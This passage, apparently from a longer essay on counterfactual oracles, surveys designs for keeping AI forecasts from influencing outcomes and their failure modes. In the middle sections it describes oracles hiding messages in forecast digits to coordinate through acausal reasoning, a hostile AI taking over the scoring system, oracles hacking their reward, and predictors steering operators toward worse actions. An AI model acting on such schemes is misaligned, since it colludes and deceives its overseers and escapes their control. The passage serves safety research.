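Rare erasures also make training slow. If they happen on 1% of questions, 1,000 training cases take about 100,000 questions.

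### What people do after an erasure

An operator who chooses not to read an answer presumably doesn't need it, but one whose answer was erased wanted it and may ask a second oracle. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the erasure events for the two oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle would then answer with $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1)$, which takes into account that people will read the second oracle's answer. The designers wanted $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$, the value without either oracle's influence.

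The company that would have made 6 shows how large the difference can be. If nobody asks a third oracle, the second oracle forecasts 6. If an erasure removes the first oracle's answer, people almost always read the second oracle's answer and the company makes 7.8, so the first oracle forecasts about 7.8. When people read that forecast, the company makes $4.2 + 0.6 \times 7.8 = 8.88$.

With more oracles in reserve, the first forecast keeps rising:

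$$6,\quad 7.8,\quad 8.88,\quad 9.53,\quad \ldots$$

The limit is 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is a rule against asking again after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that people would keep to it. Users will want answers to all their questions and may ask again in different words. Answers to different questions can also be logically connected, so an answer that people read may reveal much of one that they don't.

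The designers could have each oracle assume that every later answer gets erased too. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, the probability of five erasures in a row is one in 10 billion. Under that assumption, the oracle would describe a world of frustrated users, who might behave quite differently from the real ones.

Rubi and Johannes also consider supposing that the oracle doesn't exist, but then people who want answers will probably build one. Supposing that oracles are impossible avoids this, though that world may be too different from ours to be useful. It could still produce good research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train an oracle on such a world either, since no random draw can produce it.

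They also suggest replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives fixed forecasts. If the simpler oracle always forecast 5, the company would make $4.2 + 3 = 7.2$, so the real oracle would answer 7.2. This keeps the imagined world close to the actual one, but the designers have to choose the fixed forecast, and the answer depends on their choice.

### Other oracles and hostile systems

Two oracles can influence each other even if nobody asks a question twice. In Rubi and Johannes's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that its own answer goes unread but knows that people will read the other's.

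The numbers from the experiment work here too. Suppose investors react to whichever forecast they can see, and ignore the rare cases where both answers disappear. The two forecasts then have to satisfy

$$o_1 = 4.2 + 0.6\,o_2, \qquad o_2 = 4.2 + 0.6\,o_1.$$

The only solution is for both oracles to forecast 10.5. Neither oracle has tried to influence anyone, but together they publish the self-confirming forecast. If a single draw erased both answers, each oracle would forecast 6. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* makes this point about sharing a random number generator. Sharing one would require rival companies to coordinate.

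That post also lists dangers that remain with a single oracle, including that a hostile agent may gain control of the oracle's reward. Suppose an erasure happens, and a hostile AI takes over the scoring system before the true value of $F$ is known. It could give the oracle a top score for an answer that, if read, would have led people to build that AI sooner. The oracle doesn't know whether an erasure will happen, so it has a reason to put such a message in every answer, including those that people read.

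The hostile AI gains nothing in its own world by rewarding the oracle, so the scheme works only if the AI is willing to do it for the sake of a world where the erasure didn't happen. If it is, oracles whose forecasts cover overlapping periods could pass the message back step by step, each rewarded by the AI that the next oracle's message brings about. Short forecasting periods with gaps between them would break the chain, and so would a ban on using any oracle after an erasure until the scoring is over.

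*hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a scheme that works even if no hostile AI arises independently. Each of two oracles puts into its answer the design of an AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. If the first oracle's answer is erased, people still read the second oracle's answer and build the AI it describes, which gives the first oracle its reward. Each oracle could hide its message in the last few digits of a forecast.

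An oracle that considers only the causal effects of its answer has no reason to take part, because its message helps only the other oracle. But if the two reason alike, an oracle may treat its choice as determining the other's, as functional decision theory recommends for identical programs. A comment adds that an oracle might try this even if it only suspects that others like it exist. The post says that such oracles wouldn't automatically cooperate, because cooperation depends on their incentives, their exact decision theory and the security around them.

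Another commenter suggests a logical counterfactual as a remedy. The oracle would suppose that its own algorithm returns "Null", find every process in its simulated world that has the same logical structure, and delete those outputs too. The commenter compares this to editing a simulation so that every calculation of the millionth digit of pi comes out as 7. With two identical oracles, both forecasts would disappear and the company would make 6. Someone replied that this assumes the other oracle knows about the blank output. The remedy also doesn't affect a rival's oracle with a different design, which would keep publishing forecasts, just as a deputy with a different rule would keep pressing his button.

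A commenter on the post about random selection objected that a capable oracle might also hack the scoring system, since it is a physical system. The post's author thought the risk was much smaller if the system only measured the distance between a stored answer and a separately produced label. But an oracle that optimizes the recorded score and one that optimizes the true distance behave the same in training until one of them finds a way to cheat.

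Rubi and Johannes conclude that supposing that its answer goes unread makes an oracle safer only to the extent that the oracle ignores its influence on both the supposed world and the actual one. They know of no training method that reliably makes an oracle ignore both kinds of influence.

### Leaving out the real erasures

Holtman's version of the oracle needs no random draw. Answers are erased only in the planning world, the edited model in which the agent works out its actions, while in reality people can read every answer. Because the edit is an intervention, the oracle has a reason to be accurate even when it is certain that people will read its answer.

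*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle as a *twin network*, two linked copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in only one copy. The reward depends only on the other, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the copy where its answer is read.

Real erasures supply evidence that an edited model may lack. In the 26-company experiment, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 and a forecast of 8 leads to 9. From these two cases one can work out that a forecast of 0 would lead to 4.2. But the company makes 6 without any forecast, and one can't work that out from read forecasts, however many there are. Without erasures, the oracle would have to learn it another way, such as from records that predate it.

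*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI, which could answer questions on the assumption that its output has no effect, for instance because somebody deletes it at once. If the assumption contradicts the predictor's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer may look valid. As a safeguard, the paper proposes using a second copy of the predictor to predict whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm. This may stop a dangerous answer, but the conditional probability is still undefined.

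The predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats each released answer as an intervention. It can therefore predict that releasing a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, without assuming that nobody reads the forecast. Its training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so the design doesn't need erasures to remove an incentive to seek those effects. Separate code selects which answer to release, following written rules that people can inspect. If several forecasts would come true once released, this code chooses among them, and if none would, it can release one that comes close.

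A predictor could still be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. The other is how much training can increase that share. The proof doesn't show that either quantity is small, but Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training directly favours them.

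Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. The person who reads the answer knows this assumption is false, so if the outcome depends on her beliefs, the answer describes a world other than the one she is in. This objection is sound in the investor's case, but not in the case of the town that wants to know how bad a flood would be without a warning.

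Heitzig's alternative is to answer with a set of values instead of a single one. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each confirm themselves. An oracle that chose one of them would be making a decision for her. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set $C$. Heitzig has the oracle report the smallest set for which

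$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

If a reader narrows the answer $C$ to any smaller set $C'$ and acts on that, the result will still lie in $C$. A smallest set with this property always exists, so the oracle has no choice of answer. This set is never empty, because it must contain $f(\varnothing)$, the result if the oracle gives no answer.

If the answer must be an interval, it is often easy to find. Suppose that higher forecasts never lead to lower results, that small changes in a forecast have small effects, and that announcing a range never leads to a result that none of its individual values would produce. Heitzig proves that the interval then runs from the result without an answer to the self-confirming value reached by repeatedly updating the forecast from that result. For the company, after rescaling profits to lie between 0 and 1 and back, the updates are again 6, 7.8, 8.88 and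 so on, and the answer is the interval from 6 to 10.5. This interval contains the unread forecast, the self-confirming forecast and every forecast the chain of oracles would have given.

The smallest set can leave out some self-confirming forecasts. Heitzig gives the founder a 0.4 chance of success without an answer, and repeated updating lowers this to 0.1, so the smallest set contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. He also defines a wider answer that includes every self-confirming forecast, which in this example runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The designers have to decide in advance which of the two answers they want.

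### A forecast for each decision

Another way to remove an answer's influence is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. The forecast affects the outcome only through her action, so it has no influence once that action is given. But the predictor can still influence which action she takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) includes an example in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The reader picks the action with the higher forecast, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

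If the predictor is honest, she picks the first action, and its expected score is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If it instead gives the first action only a 0.2 chance of success, she picks the second. Its expected score is then

$$0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.75 \ln 0.75 \approx -0.56.$$

The predictor scores higher by steering her towards the worse action, because its outcome is easier to predict. A false prediction about the other action doesn't lower the predictor's score, because she never takes that action.

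As Hudson notes, Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a reader can get honest forecasts if she gives every action some chance of being chosen at random. This works for the same reason that random erasure does, and it has the same drawback, since very small probabilities require a lot of training data. She would also have to be willing to take terrible actions occasionally.

Hudson's own solution is to score two or more predictors against each other. If the operator switches to a more predictable action, all of them can predict more accurately, so none gains an advantage by causing the switch. Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities and the operator has a suitable rule for choosing between conflicting forecasts, she picks the best action in every equilibrium.

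The predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about the action she takes, but only a weak one to be honest about the others, meaning that lying about those doesn't raise their scores. A very large lie can lower a predictor's score, because a competitor may be able to get her to choose that action, which would expose the lie. This protection disappears if she is an operator who presses her shutdown button whenever the log shows a fault, regardless of the forecasts. When she does, forecasts about leaving the button alone can't affect anyone's score.
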